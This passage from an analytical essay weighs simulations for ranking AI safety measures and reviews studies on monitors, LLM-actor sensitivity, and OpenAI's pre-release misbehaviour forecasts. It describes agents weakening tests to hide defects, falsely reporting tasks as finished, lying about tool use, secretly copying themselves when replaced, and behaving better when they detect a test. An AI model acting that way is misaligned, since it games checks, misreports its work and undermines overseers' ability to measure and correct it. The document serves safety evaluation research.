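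The third difficulty is that the same settings can lead to different stable outcomes. For example, staff might come to trust the alerts and read them, in which case the monitor lets through 10 harmful actions a month, or they might stop reading them, in which case it lets through 40. If each happens in half of the runs, the average is 25, which is worse than the 20 under restricted permissions but typical of neither outcome. Variance is also a poor summary when results cluster around two values. It is more useful to find out which assumptions lead staff to give up on the alerts, and then compare the measures separately for when staff read them and when they don't.

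*Sensitivity analysis*, a protocol for agent-based models, treats the direction in which an outcome moves and which inputs have the greatest impact as separate questions. It adapts a plot of the outcome against one input, with one line for each setting of the other inputs, to show whether some lines rise while others fall. *'One size does not fit all'* (2020) argues that the right method depends on what the model is for. For a ranking, the best first step after a Morris screening is probably to plot one measure's lead over another in this way and look for lines that cross zero, where the ranking reverses.

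### Testing signs in 600 versions of a software team

*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) tests whether the predicted effects of AI on software teams change sign under different assumptions. The simulation follows a team of eight developers for a year, after a four-week warm-up. Developers write changes, reviewers check them, automated tests look for defects, and the team releases the changes to users. AI can write the code, or it can act as an agent that writes tests, repairs failed builds and helps with releases and recovery.

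Twelve parameters describe what AI does, and nobody has measured any of them directly for this process, so Alenezi gave them wide ranges. For example, AI could make developers anywhere from 20% slower to 60% faster, and AI-written code could have from 0.8 to 1.8 times as many defects as human code. Alenezi drew 600 combinations with Latin-hypercube sampling, which divides each range into 600 equal slices and takes one value from each. For every combination, the simulation ran a weak team and a strong team with better tests, more reviewers, smaller changes and faster releases. Each team worked without AI, with AI-written code, with agents, and with both. Repeating each case six times with common random numbers gave 28,800 runs.

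Alenezi then counted how often each predicted sign held:

| Prediction | Weak team | Strong team |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code raises the share of releases that fail | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| AI-written code makes recovery from failures slower | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Agents make recovery faster | 100% | 100% |
| Agents lower the share of releases that fail | 99.0% | 49.7% |

Six of the predictions held in at least 94% of draws for both teams. For the last row, a regression showed that almost all of the variation in the strong team came from one parameter, the probability of masking. Alenezi uses this term for when an automated test finds a defect and an agent hides it, for instance by weakening the test, instead of fixing it. The probability ranged from 0 to 0.3. When it was below 0.05, agents lowered the strong team's failure rate in every draw. Between 0.10 and 0.15 they did so in 72% of draws,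 and from 0.20 upwards in only 2.5%. The strong team was more exposed to masking because its better tests found more defects for the agents to hide.

The breakdown shows that whether agents help depends mostly on masking, which a company could measure in its own repair logs. The overall 49.7% means little by itself because it depends on the range of masking values Alenezi chose. Agents would have helped in at least 86% of draws if masking had ranged only up to 0.1, and in roughly a quarter if it had ranged up to 0.6.

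The point at which the sign changed also depended on which outcome was measured. Agents led to more frequent releases, so the share that failed could fall even when the number of failures rose. When masking was between 0.10 and 0.15, agents reduced the strong team's failed releases per week in only 13% of draws.

Alenezi warns that these percentages are "not posterior probabilities" and that six repetitions leave some noise in them. Even a result of 100% doesn't rule out exceptions. By the rule of three, 600 draws without an exception are compatible with exceptions in about 0.5% of the combinations, and the true combination could be one of them.

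The draws also don't change the model's structure. In the main version, developers always have more work waiting, so faster coding produces more changes and longer queues for reviewers. At the central values, AI-written code made the weak team's changes take 10% longer to reach users, and it shortened that time in only 13% of the 600 draws. Alenezi then ran a version in which AI speeds up coding but doesn't increase the number of changes. With that one assumption different, AI-written code shortened the time to reach users by 2.5% instead of lengthening it. Failed releases still rose, but by less.

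Most of Alenezi's tests check whether an effect is positive or negative. To test a ranking in the same way, the company would count how often the monitor beats restricted permissions across the draws, look for the parameters that determine which one wins, and repeat the analysis with a differently structured simulation.

### Reporting when each measure wins

Some researchers think an uncertain model shouldn't produce a single winner. Bankes (1992) distinguishes predictive models from exploratory ones in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, written at RAND for the US Army. A predictive model has passed experimental tests, so its output is evidence about the world. Without such tests, a model is exploratory, and each run shows only what follows from a particular set of assumptions. Sensitivity analysis is then "the main result" rather than a final check.

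Bankes illustrates the alternative with a story about a combat simulation that its builders keep expanding until it has millions of lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs, which makes a thorough sensitivity analysis impossible. Now and then someone finds a small change that greatly changes the outcome, which upsets the people using the simulation to justify their spending.

Exploratory modelling looks for conclusions that hold in every plausible version of the model. Sometimes a few well-chosen cases are enough. Suppose a vendor offers the company a cheaper monitor that catches at most 55% of harmful actions. It loses to restricted permissions even if agents never adapt, so the company can reject it without knowing anything about adaptation. Bankes calls this an a fortiori argument, and readers can check it without trusting the program. Bankes admits that nobody can examine every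 plausible model, and that people must judge which ones to try. Their judgement can bring back the bias that exploration was supposed to remove.

Robust decision making turns this idea into a procedure. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it for deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on a best estimate of the future. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. The analyst starts with a plan, simulates it under thousands of different assumptions, finds the conditions in which it does badly, tries to improve it, and repeats the process with the improved plan.

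Scenario discovery finds the conditions under which a plan fails by searching for a short description that fits most of the draws in which it failed and few of the others. In the example with adaptation, the monitor loses in 62.5% of draws. The description "the monitor initially catches less than 70%" covers 73% of those losses, and the monitor loses in 92% of the draws that fit it. The description "adaptation lowers the monitor's catch rate by more than 15 points" is worse on both measures, covering 65% of the losses, with the monitor losing in 81% of the draws that fit.

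Because this example is simple, the company can work out exactly when the monitor wins. It wins if it still catches more than 60% of harmful actions after agents have adapted to it. This condition is more useful to a manager than "the monitor wins in 37.5% of draws" because the company can check whether it holds.

It also suggests a better plan, in which the company buys the monitor, tests it every month with harmless imitations of harmful actions, and switches to restricted permissions if it catches fewer than 60%. In the worst case, switching after the first month would limit the extra harm to 20 actions, compared with 240 if the company kept the monitor for a year. But switching costs money, and 100 test actions would measure a catch rate near 60% with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The imitations would also have to include the agents' latest tricks, or the monitor would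 keep passing the test while missing real harmful actions.

### The ranges are guesses too

Someone could object that this replaces one guess with two. The company didn't know *r*, so it guessed a lower limit of 0.5 and an upper limit of 0.9, and every percentage, index and regret depended on those limits. If it had set the monitor's maximum loss from adaptation at 60 points instead of 30, the monitor would have won in 19% of draws. With a maximum of 10 points, it would have won in 62.5%.

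An analyst can exploit this freedom. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer, who suspected that modellers avoid global methods because an honest range of inputs can give an inconveniently wide range of results, and that they may then "massage" the inputs until the result looks better. For politically charged models, Saltelli and colleagues recommend sensitivity auditing, in which an analyst checks whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainties. Ranges that are too narrow make a favoured measure look safe, while ranges that are too wide can make a good measure look as uncertain as a bad one. The company can reduce the temptation by having someone with no stake in the result set the ranges before the final sweep, and by including those ranges in its registration.

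The reversal point doesn't depend on the ranges the company chose. The monitor wins when *r* − *a* is above *b*, so a reader who disagrees with the ranges can still judge whether the real deployment meets that condition. This works less well when ten inputs decide the winner and no short description covers when each measure wins. In that case, the simulation may not be able to rank the measures.

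Rough ranges can also help the company decide which measurement is worth making. With its original ranges, permissions are the better choice on average, letting through 20 harmful actions a month against 22.5 for the monitor. If the company could learn *r* exactly before choosing, it would sometimes switch to the monitor, which would prevent 1.4 harmful actions a month on average. Learning *a* instead would prevent 0.8, and learning both would prevent 1.9. These figures also depend on the guessed ranges, but a mistake here would do little harm, because the company would only have measured the less useful number first.

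The company can only set ranges for assumptions it has noticed. Alenezi discovered that the weak team's delay depended on an endless supply of work only after questioning that assumption and building a second version of the model. The company could ask an engineer who thinks restricted permissions will rank first to build a competing version of its simulation, since that person has the strongest reason to look for what the first version left out.

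## When the simulated actors are language models

An engineer who builds a competing version of the company's simulation still has to specify what an agent does after the monitor or a locked folder stops it. In the first version, every agent tries again once, which was a guess. The engineer could instead put a real language model in the simulation, show it the refusal and record what it does. Researchers also use language models to play people and organisations, such as users, companies and regulators.

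Using language models as the actors makes the simulated behaviour more varied. A model that is blocked from deleting a file might ask another agent with wider access to delete it, or report the task as finished when it isn't. An agent that follows written rules would do these things only if its programmer had anticipated them.

The drawback is that nobody can read a language model's decision rule. In the rule-based version, the company can lower the share of agents that try again from 100% to 50% and see whether the ranking changes. With language models, the company can't set that share directly, because it depends on the text the agents receive, including the refusal itself. Suppose the monitor replies "Action blocked, please revise" and a locked folder replies "Permission denied". With the company's earlier figures, the monitor ranks first if agents try again after both messages, but second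 if they give up after "Permission denied". The ranking then depends on the wording of two error messages, which the company may never have listed among its assumptions.

### How a bulleted list cut cooperation from 98% to 23%

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured how much such choices can matter. They had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In each round, both players get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers tested four models and ran each condition 30 times.

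Every player received a short character description with instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in its opponent and adjust its strategy. Only the format of the description varied, between a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2.

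The table also had a large effect. Against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. That is the largest possible difference, because cooperating in every round earns 3 points per round and defecting in every round earns 5.

The same team extended the work in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list, a drop of 75.2 points. DeepSeek looked a little less steady than before; its cooperation rate differed by 7.7 points between its most and least cooperative formats.

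The two descriptions also differ in wording. The paragraph ends with "while staying competitive", which becomes a separate command in the list, "Stay strategic and competitive", so some of the drop may come from the wording rather than the layout. That would still be a problem for someone building a simulation, who would probably treat the two versions as the same.

Much of the effect appeared only when the models played each other. Switching GPT-5.2 from the paragraph to the list changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points against four simple programs and by 75 points against another copy of itself. Playing another copy also enlarged the effect in Claude and Gemini but reduced it in DeepSeek. The increase probably occurs because one player's defection gives the other a reason to defect in the next round. A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore underestimate how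 much a change of wording will matter once they work together.

Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the choices as cooperating "fairly" or exploiting the other player generally raised cooperation. Presenting the record of earlier rounds as a story instead of a table, or adding summary statistics, usually made little difference.

The other experiment simulated a social network of 100 users with fixed opinions on regulating advanced AI. Over 15 rounds, active users could post, repost, reply or do nothing, and they saw posts only from their direct neighbours. Ye and colleagues measured the share of interaction between users on the same side. With GPT-5.2, that share was 46% in the network where like-minded users were least connected to each other, and 54% in two networks where they were somewhat more connected. Real networks differ in the same way, so this variation doesn't make the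 simulation fragile, but a claim about echo chambers should specify the kind of network.

It is harder to justify results that change with the format of the users' descriptions. In the follow-up, Ye and colleagues compared bullet points with prose in the same network. Across the two formats, GPT-5.2 users chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but the same person to repost or reply to only 55.1% of the time. Some of that disagreement is probably chance, because two runs with identical text would also differ. But users described in prose interacted with the other side about 5 percentage points more often, and that shift is too large and consistent to be chance.

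Different settings turned out to be harmless in the two papers. In the position paper, showing each user ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while changing how often users were active made no significant difference. In the follow-up, which also used GPT-5.2, activity mattered and the number of posts didn't. A company therefore can't safely skip a check because another simulation passed it.

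Format also affects ordinary safety tests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked models the same questions with and without multiple-choice answers, and measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The two versions needed different scoring methods, so the gap doesn't show that the models became safer or less safe. In a larger experiment with six models, each question was split into parts for separate copies of a model to answer. This made Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

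### How much checking a ranking needs

Ye and colleagues argue that the checking should match the claim, and they distinguish three levels.

| Claim | What the simulation is for | Checks it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory probe | Suggesting a hypothesis or showing that something could happen | The result doesn't come from a single prompt, seed or model |
| Mechanism claim | Explaining why an outcome occurs | Stronger tests that also vary the actors' descriptions and memory, how they interact, their environment and the outcome measure |
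| Policy or intervention claim | Judging which measures to adopt | The strictest audit, because people may take the simulated effects as predictions |

More open-ended simulations and higher stakes also call for more checking. A ranking of safety measures belongs in the last row, but Ye and colleagues don't say how many wordings or models would be enough. Their procedure is to state the claim, list changes that shouldn't affect it, register the tests and the standard for passing them, report how far the results move, and then label the claim robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

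Like any other assumption, the wording matters to a ranking mainly if changing it changes the gap between the measures. A simulation might still rank two measures correctly even if a new wording shifts cooperation by 76 points, because the change might affect both about equally. To find out, the company has to try each wording with both measures.

It should also spread its runs over several wordings. Suppose the monitor's lead averages 5 harmful actions across all reasonable wordings, with a standard deviation of 6 between wordings. If the company runs each measure 30 times with one wording, it has about a 21% chance of ranking the measures wrongly, and thousands more runs would barely reduce this. If it instead runs each measure three times with each of ten wordings, the chance falls to about 1%. This partly answers the objection, which Ye and colleagues discuss, that small laboratories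 can't afford robustness audits.

The calculation treats all the wordings as equally good, which is reasonable for simulated people because no single text is the correct description of a real employee. But AI agents in a real deployment have specific instructions, so the company should use those in its simulation and try other wordings mainly to see whether a future edit could reverse the ranking.

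### When a language model stands in for a person

Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg wrote a critical review of simulations in which language models play people. As Ye and colleagues summarise their argument, language models may make simulated behaviour more realistic, but they also add new sources of uncertainty. Nobody can see why a model acts as it does, its behaviour varies at random and with the prompt, and it may have cultural biases. The training that makes models safe and helpful can also affect how they play a person. Agent-based models were already hard to check against real data, and Larooij and Törnberg regard validation as the central challenge for those that use language models.

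Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, warn that readers can mistake fluent writing for realistic behaviour. A simulated employee's complaint about a locked folder may sound natural, but it isn't evidence that a real employee would complain. They also warn that the actors may drift towards an average, socially acceptable personality, even if the researcher gives each a different background.

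This could easily bias a ranking. For example, one real employee in a hundred might get around restricted permissions by lending an agent a colleague's password. If a language model plays every employee as conscientious, the simulation will contain no borrowed passwords and will make restricted permissions look better than they are. Adding more simulated employees won't help if they are all equally well behaved.

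There is still a good case for these simulations. The older method required researchers to write every social tendency by hand, which also left out behaviours and introduced biases. Some decisions, such as a regulator's response to an incident report, depend on reading and are hard to reduce to a formula. Ye and colleagues respond to the objection that other methods are sensitive too by noting that those fields have developed standard checks, which simulations with language models mostly lack. They think a result that survives such checks deserves more weight than one that doesn't, but less than evidence from real people.

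Taillandier and colleagues would accept language-model actors in teaching games, and in exploratory work if any pattern found still appears with new seeds, paraphrased prompts and different models, and if real evidence could prove it wrong. For explaining causes, they want the language model to make only limited decisions inside a simulation with explicit rules, and to explain more than simple written rules would. They consider precise forecasts from such simulations unjustified.

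### Private benchmarks in a simulated AI market

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a simulation of this mixed kind at Stanford. AI companies compare their models using standard tests called benchmarks, and they can raise their scores by preparing for the test without making the model more useful. Keeping the test questions private is a common remedy. Dave and colleagues wanted to know whether it brings scores closer to how satisfied users are.

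One study simulated six AI companies over 40 monthly rounds. Language models decided how the companies divided their budgets, how a regulator responded and where funders put their money. Written rules controlled the scores, the media and 51 groups of users. Each AI product had six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge, and each of 13 benchmarks weighted them differently. The study also included a version in which written rules replaced the language models.

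Replacing public benchmarks with private ones narrowed the gap between score and user satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The simulation represents privacy partly by changing the weights, so a private test's score reflects a somewhat different mix of abilities from the public one's.

An invented example shows how this can widen the gap between a product's score and its users' satisfaction. Suppose a medical benchmark weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35, and a product scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. Its public score is 60.5. If the private test weights the two equally, its score rises to 65, although the product hasn't changed. If user satisfaction stays at 55, the gap grows from 5.5 to 10.

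Dave and colleagues checked that the changed weights caused the pattern by running a null condition, in which reporting was still private but the weights stayed the same. Each benchmark's gap then widened in 40–70% of runs, about as often as expected by chance. With the changed weights, the three gaps widened in all ten language-model runs and at least 96% of the rule-based runs. Secrecy and delayed reporting therefore can't explain the pattern.

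The language-model and rule-based versions agreed on the direction of the change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on how a particular language model plans a budget. But both versions used the same scoring formula, so comparing them couldn't reveal a mistake in it.

The rule-based and language-model versions also had little scope to produce different results. Dave and colleagues scored the products' abilities at the end of the runs with both sets of weights. This calculation gave the right direction of change for all 13 benchmarks, and in the rule-based version it accounted for 93–96% of the change. The simulated companies mattered mainly because their investments determined which abilities became strong. The same calculation with the starting abilities gave the wrong direction for three benchmarks.

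The type of actor can matter more for other questions. In a smaller comparison about conflicts of interest among the organisations that run benchmarks, market concentration moved in opposite directions in the two versions.

The list of benchmarks also affected which gaps widened. When the simulation started with a test of expert knowledge, the clinical and legal reasoning gaps never widened in the rule-based runs, but the instruction-following gap still did. Measuring satisfaction only among users who care most about safety changed the direction for four of the 13 benchmarks.

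Dave and colleagues call the simulation a source of hypotheses because they chose the benchmark weights themselves and didn't test whether any real private benchmark shifts credit in this way. They also can't observe the true abilities of real products, or find two otherwise identical markets with different benchmark rules. Their hypothesis is still useful because it makes a specific prediction that researchers could look for on real leaderboards. It predicts that making a benchmark private will widen the gap if the private questions give more credit for abilities in which companies have already invested heavily.

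### The safest rule for one model was the worst for another

The actors in *Institutional Red-Teaming* are AI agents playing AI agents, so the study doesn't need to assume that a language model behaves like a person. It compares five rules for what happens when a group of agents fails at a shared task. Three agents share 12 units of resources unequally and have three rounds to contribute enough to reach a target. After a failed round, one rule eliminates the poorest agent, another the richest, and another an agent chosen at random. Under the fourth rule, the agents vote on whom to eliminate. The all-or-nothing rule eliminates everyone if the group is still short after the last round. Elimination stands for consequences such as shutting an agent down.

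The study covered 228 combinations of resources and targets with seven models, for 33,924 games in total. The table gives the average share of agents eliminated for three of the models.

| Rule after a failure | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| Random agent | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| Vote | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| Poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 46% |
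| Richest agent | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro but the worst for Claude Haiku 4.5. The all-or-nothing rule was the safest for every model except Gemini 3 Pro. A company that chose the safest rule for one model could therefore end up with the worst rule after switching to another.

Across all seven models and 228 combinations, eliminating the poorest agent was never clearly the safest rule. The study also reports that this rule eliminated a poorest agent in 30–87% of games. That partly follows from the rule itself, which removes the poorest agent whenever an early round fails, but it also shows how often the agents let a round fail. In one setup, the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and need 10, so the two richer agents could reach the target on their own, but the poorest is still eliminated if nobody contributes in the first round.

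A further experiment tested whether the agents were responding to the rule's description. It removed the sentence saying that the poorest agent would be eliminated but kept the rule. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the share in which a poorest agent was eliminated fell from 81% to 22%. Unlike rewriting a paragraph as a list, removing that sentence also removed information. When the study kept the information and only made the language less dramatic, the share in three-round games fell only from 87% to 84%. Removing the sentence had less effect over three rounds, where the share was 65%, because agents could often work out the rule after seeing the first elimination.

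These results come from a simple game in which the agents can't talk to one another. The study recommends repeating the test for each deployment, and again after any change to the model, the prompt or the rule.

### A safety lead or a group chat?

The teams in *Aligning AI Teams* do work closer to a real deployment. Besides the sepsis software, Srinivasan and colleagues had them build a program that recommends 50 news articles. The program was supposed to keep misinformation to 5% of the list and attract five million views, but again it was impossible to do both. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of articles without misinformation in the second. The table shows how much each added measure raised that score on average, compared with a team that had none.

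| Added to the team | Sepsis software | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |

A safety lead did about twice as well as a group chat on the sepsis software, but did worse on the recommender. The lead beat the chat with four of the five models on the sepsis software and with two of the five on the recommender.

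The evidence for combining a safety lead with a written specification is much stronger. The combination beat the group chat with all five models on both tasks, although one of the ten margins was only 0.6 points. This is fairly good evidence for choosing it over the group chat, at least for a company whose agents run on Claude, the only family of models in the study. The reversals in *Institutional Red-Teaming* are a good reason to repeat the comparison before relying on it for another developer's models.

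The size of the problem varied even more. On the sepsis task, a team of Mythos Preview agents without added measures caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent, the largest gap of the five models. On the recommender, the same model had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company couldn't have predicted from one task how much its team of agents needed added measures on the other.

Researchers can read what the agents wrote and did, though not their decision rules. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents, apparently because each agent kept to its own part of the work. On the sepsis task, the three behaviours statistically accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the specification's.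 The specification seems to have made the agents more cautious in general. On the recommender task, the three behaviours didn't account for a significant part of any measure's benefit.

This explanation is less well supported than the comparison of scores. The researchers assigned the safety measures to the teams but only observed whether the agents tested and fixed the program. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgement, though it had to support each positive finding with a quotation.

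The company can use transcripts to replace the guess about blocked agents. It could run its real agents with their real instructions in a copy of its file system, let each measure block 200 actions, and count how many agents try again. This would estimate the share of blocked agents that try again under each measure to within about 7 percentage points, unless the agents notice that they are in a test and behave differently. The company could then put both shares into the rule-based simulation and vary them to see when the ranking changes.

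## Checking simulated results against real outcomes

Measuring how often blocked agents try again removes one guess from the simulation, but the company still has only a simulated ranking. To find out whether that ranking can be trusted, someone has to compare the simulation with a real deployment. Several tests can do this, and a wrong model can pass some of them much more easily than others.

### Four kinds of check

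The easiest check is to have someone who knows the deployment look through a few simulated weeks and say whether they seem plausible. This catches crude mistakes. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) examines a simulated safety leaderboard for robots. The leaderboard's scoring program gave a robot a higher risk score when it completed more tasks, which could steer users towards less capable robots. The paper recommends rerunning the scoring program on a robot that does nothing whenever the program changes. The company could do the same with an agent that never acts, which should cause no harmful actions.

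Passing this check is weak evidence, especially when language models play the actors. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) contrasts two ways of presenting the same situation. In the first, a short paragraph tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. In the second, an agent receives lunch plans, a fire safety policy and office gossip, and one cheerful email mentions the replacement in passing. A sensible answer to the first may be a poor guide to behaviour in the second, where nobody has pointed out that there is a decision to make. The paper concedes that the evidence so far is preliminary, but a simulation that sums up each situation in a short paragraph has the same weakness.

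A stricter check is whether the simulation reproduces several known facts about the deployment at once. Ecologists call this pattern-oriented modelling. The modeller lists patterns seen in the real system, builds several versions of the model, and discards any version that doesn't reproduce every pattern. A wrong version may easily match one pattern, but it is less likely to match several. If it has a 1 in 5 chance of matching each of three unrelated patterns, it has a 1 in 125 chance of matching all three.

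Suppose the company's logs show 50 harmful actions a month, half of them leaks, and the harmful actions tend to come in bursts from the same agent. A simulation that draws each harmful action independently can match the total and the share of leaks, but not the bursts. It can match all three if an agent that goes wrong once is likely to go wrong again. The bursts matter for the ranking because a monitor that ends the session at the first alert would then prevent several harmful actions at a time.

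The third check, predicting data not used to build the model, is not enough for comparing measures. If the company used the monitor in both January and February, the rule "next month will be like this month" might predict February very well, but it doesn't predict how well restricted permissions would work.

The strongest check is to predict the effect of a change before making it. The company would record the simulation's prediction for a switch from the monitor to permissions, then make the switch and compare the prediction with the real count. To pass, the simulation has to be right about what the measures do, which is what the ranking depends on.

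### How OpenAI forecast its own models' misbehaviour

The best example of this last kind of check in AI safety is the replay study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, although the change it predicts is a new model and not a new safety measure. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
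2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for grading each kind of misbehaviour, then count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results. It used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from users who let OpenAI use their data. It excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. A language model did the grading before and after release, so a behaviour it always overlooks would be missing from both the forecast and the outcome.

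Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before the team knew the outcomes, and the final set came after the model's release. OpenAI registered a first set on 6 March 2026, released the model, improved the simulation, and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first used "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. OpenAI already used this set in its safety reports. The second assumed that each rate would stay the same as it was under the previous model.

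### Twelve directions out of thirteen

Among the kinds of misbehaviour that the challenging prompts also cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

The gap is large, but only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts, and part of the gap comes from three cases on extremist content. Those three account for half of the challenging prompts' six misses. The prompts drew no unsafe replies from either model, so the predicted change was zero. Without those cases, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 8 and the challenging prompts in 9.

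Selecting the 13 cases by how much the real rate changed also favors the simulation. Before a release, a developer knows only how large a change the simulation predicts. By the study's rounded rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases, and it got the direction right in 10 of them. That is still a good result, and it is closer to what a developer can expect in practice.

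The forecasts of the rates themselves were more mixed. The table gives five of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
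| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are very accurate, but the last, for calculator hacking, is 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behavior would fall sharply, but it tripled.

Across 60 forecasts for the three newer models, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. When calculated from the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, it is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates.

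The registered test had a similar result. OpenAI had predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. Each forecast was scored by how surprising the real counts would be if it were correct. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average, with a *p*-value of 0.66, so the data don't support the prediction. Large losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed a large gain on lying about tools. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

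A typing error briefly made this result look better. The team had entered the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse and put the simulation ahead on average. Williams and colleagues published both versions, along with a correction that strengthened the challenging prompts. After that correction, the simulation still estimated rates better than the challenging prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of misbehaviour (*p* = 0.047), but the team no longer treats this as a confirmed prediction because they had already seen the outcomes.

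### Errors from the simulator and errors from the traffic

A forecast like this can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users send the new model different messages. To measure these errors separately, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations after the release. If the environment had been perfect, the simulated rates would have matched the real ones, so any difference is environment error. They also compared that simulation with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations. The model and environment are the same in both, so any difference between the two simulations is traffic error.

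The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from the real service, a mismatch it has since fixed.

This is encouraging for OpenAI but less so for the company, because errors in the simulated environment can easily favour one safety measure over another. Restricted permissions work through the file system, so their result changes much more than the monitor's if a simulated folder opens when the real one wouldn't, or stays locked when the real one would open.

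Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce. OpenAI gave the model that imitates a coding agent's tools several aids: the original record, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. Without these aids, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. This test is demanding, but it only checks whether the simulation is plausible. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) provides better evidence, reporting that GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates of misbehaviour as a coding agent agreed to roughly within the margin of error.

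Traffic error may be smaller, but it will remain. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's hidden instructions may explain part of the weekly variation.

### Can the model tell that it's in a test?

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test as a test. A model might behave well only while it thinks someone is checking, in which case a simulation would understate harm, possibly by more for one measure than another. For example, a measure that returns "Blocked by the safety monitor" reveals to an agent that something is watching it, whereas one that returns "Permission denied" looks like an everyday error.

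Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Its reasoning discusses how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

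Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that suggest a test, such as exam-style questions. The few real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The simulated rates are all slightly lower than the real ones. A commenter on the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggests that models often mention tests when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this happens less in a simulation without imitation tools. If so, a low average could mislead the company, whose safety measures work by making actions fail.

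### What outsiders can do with old public chats

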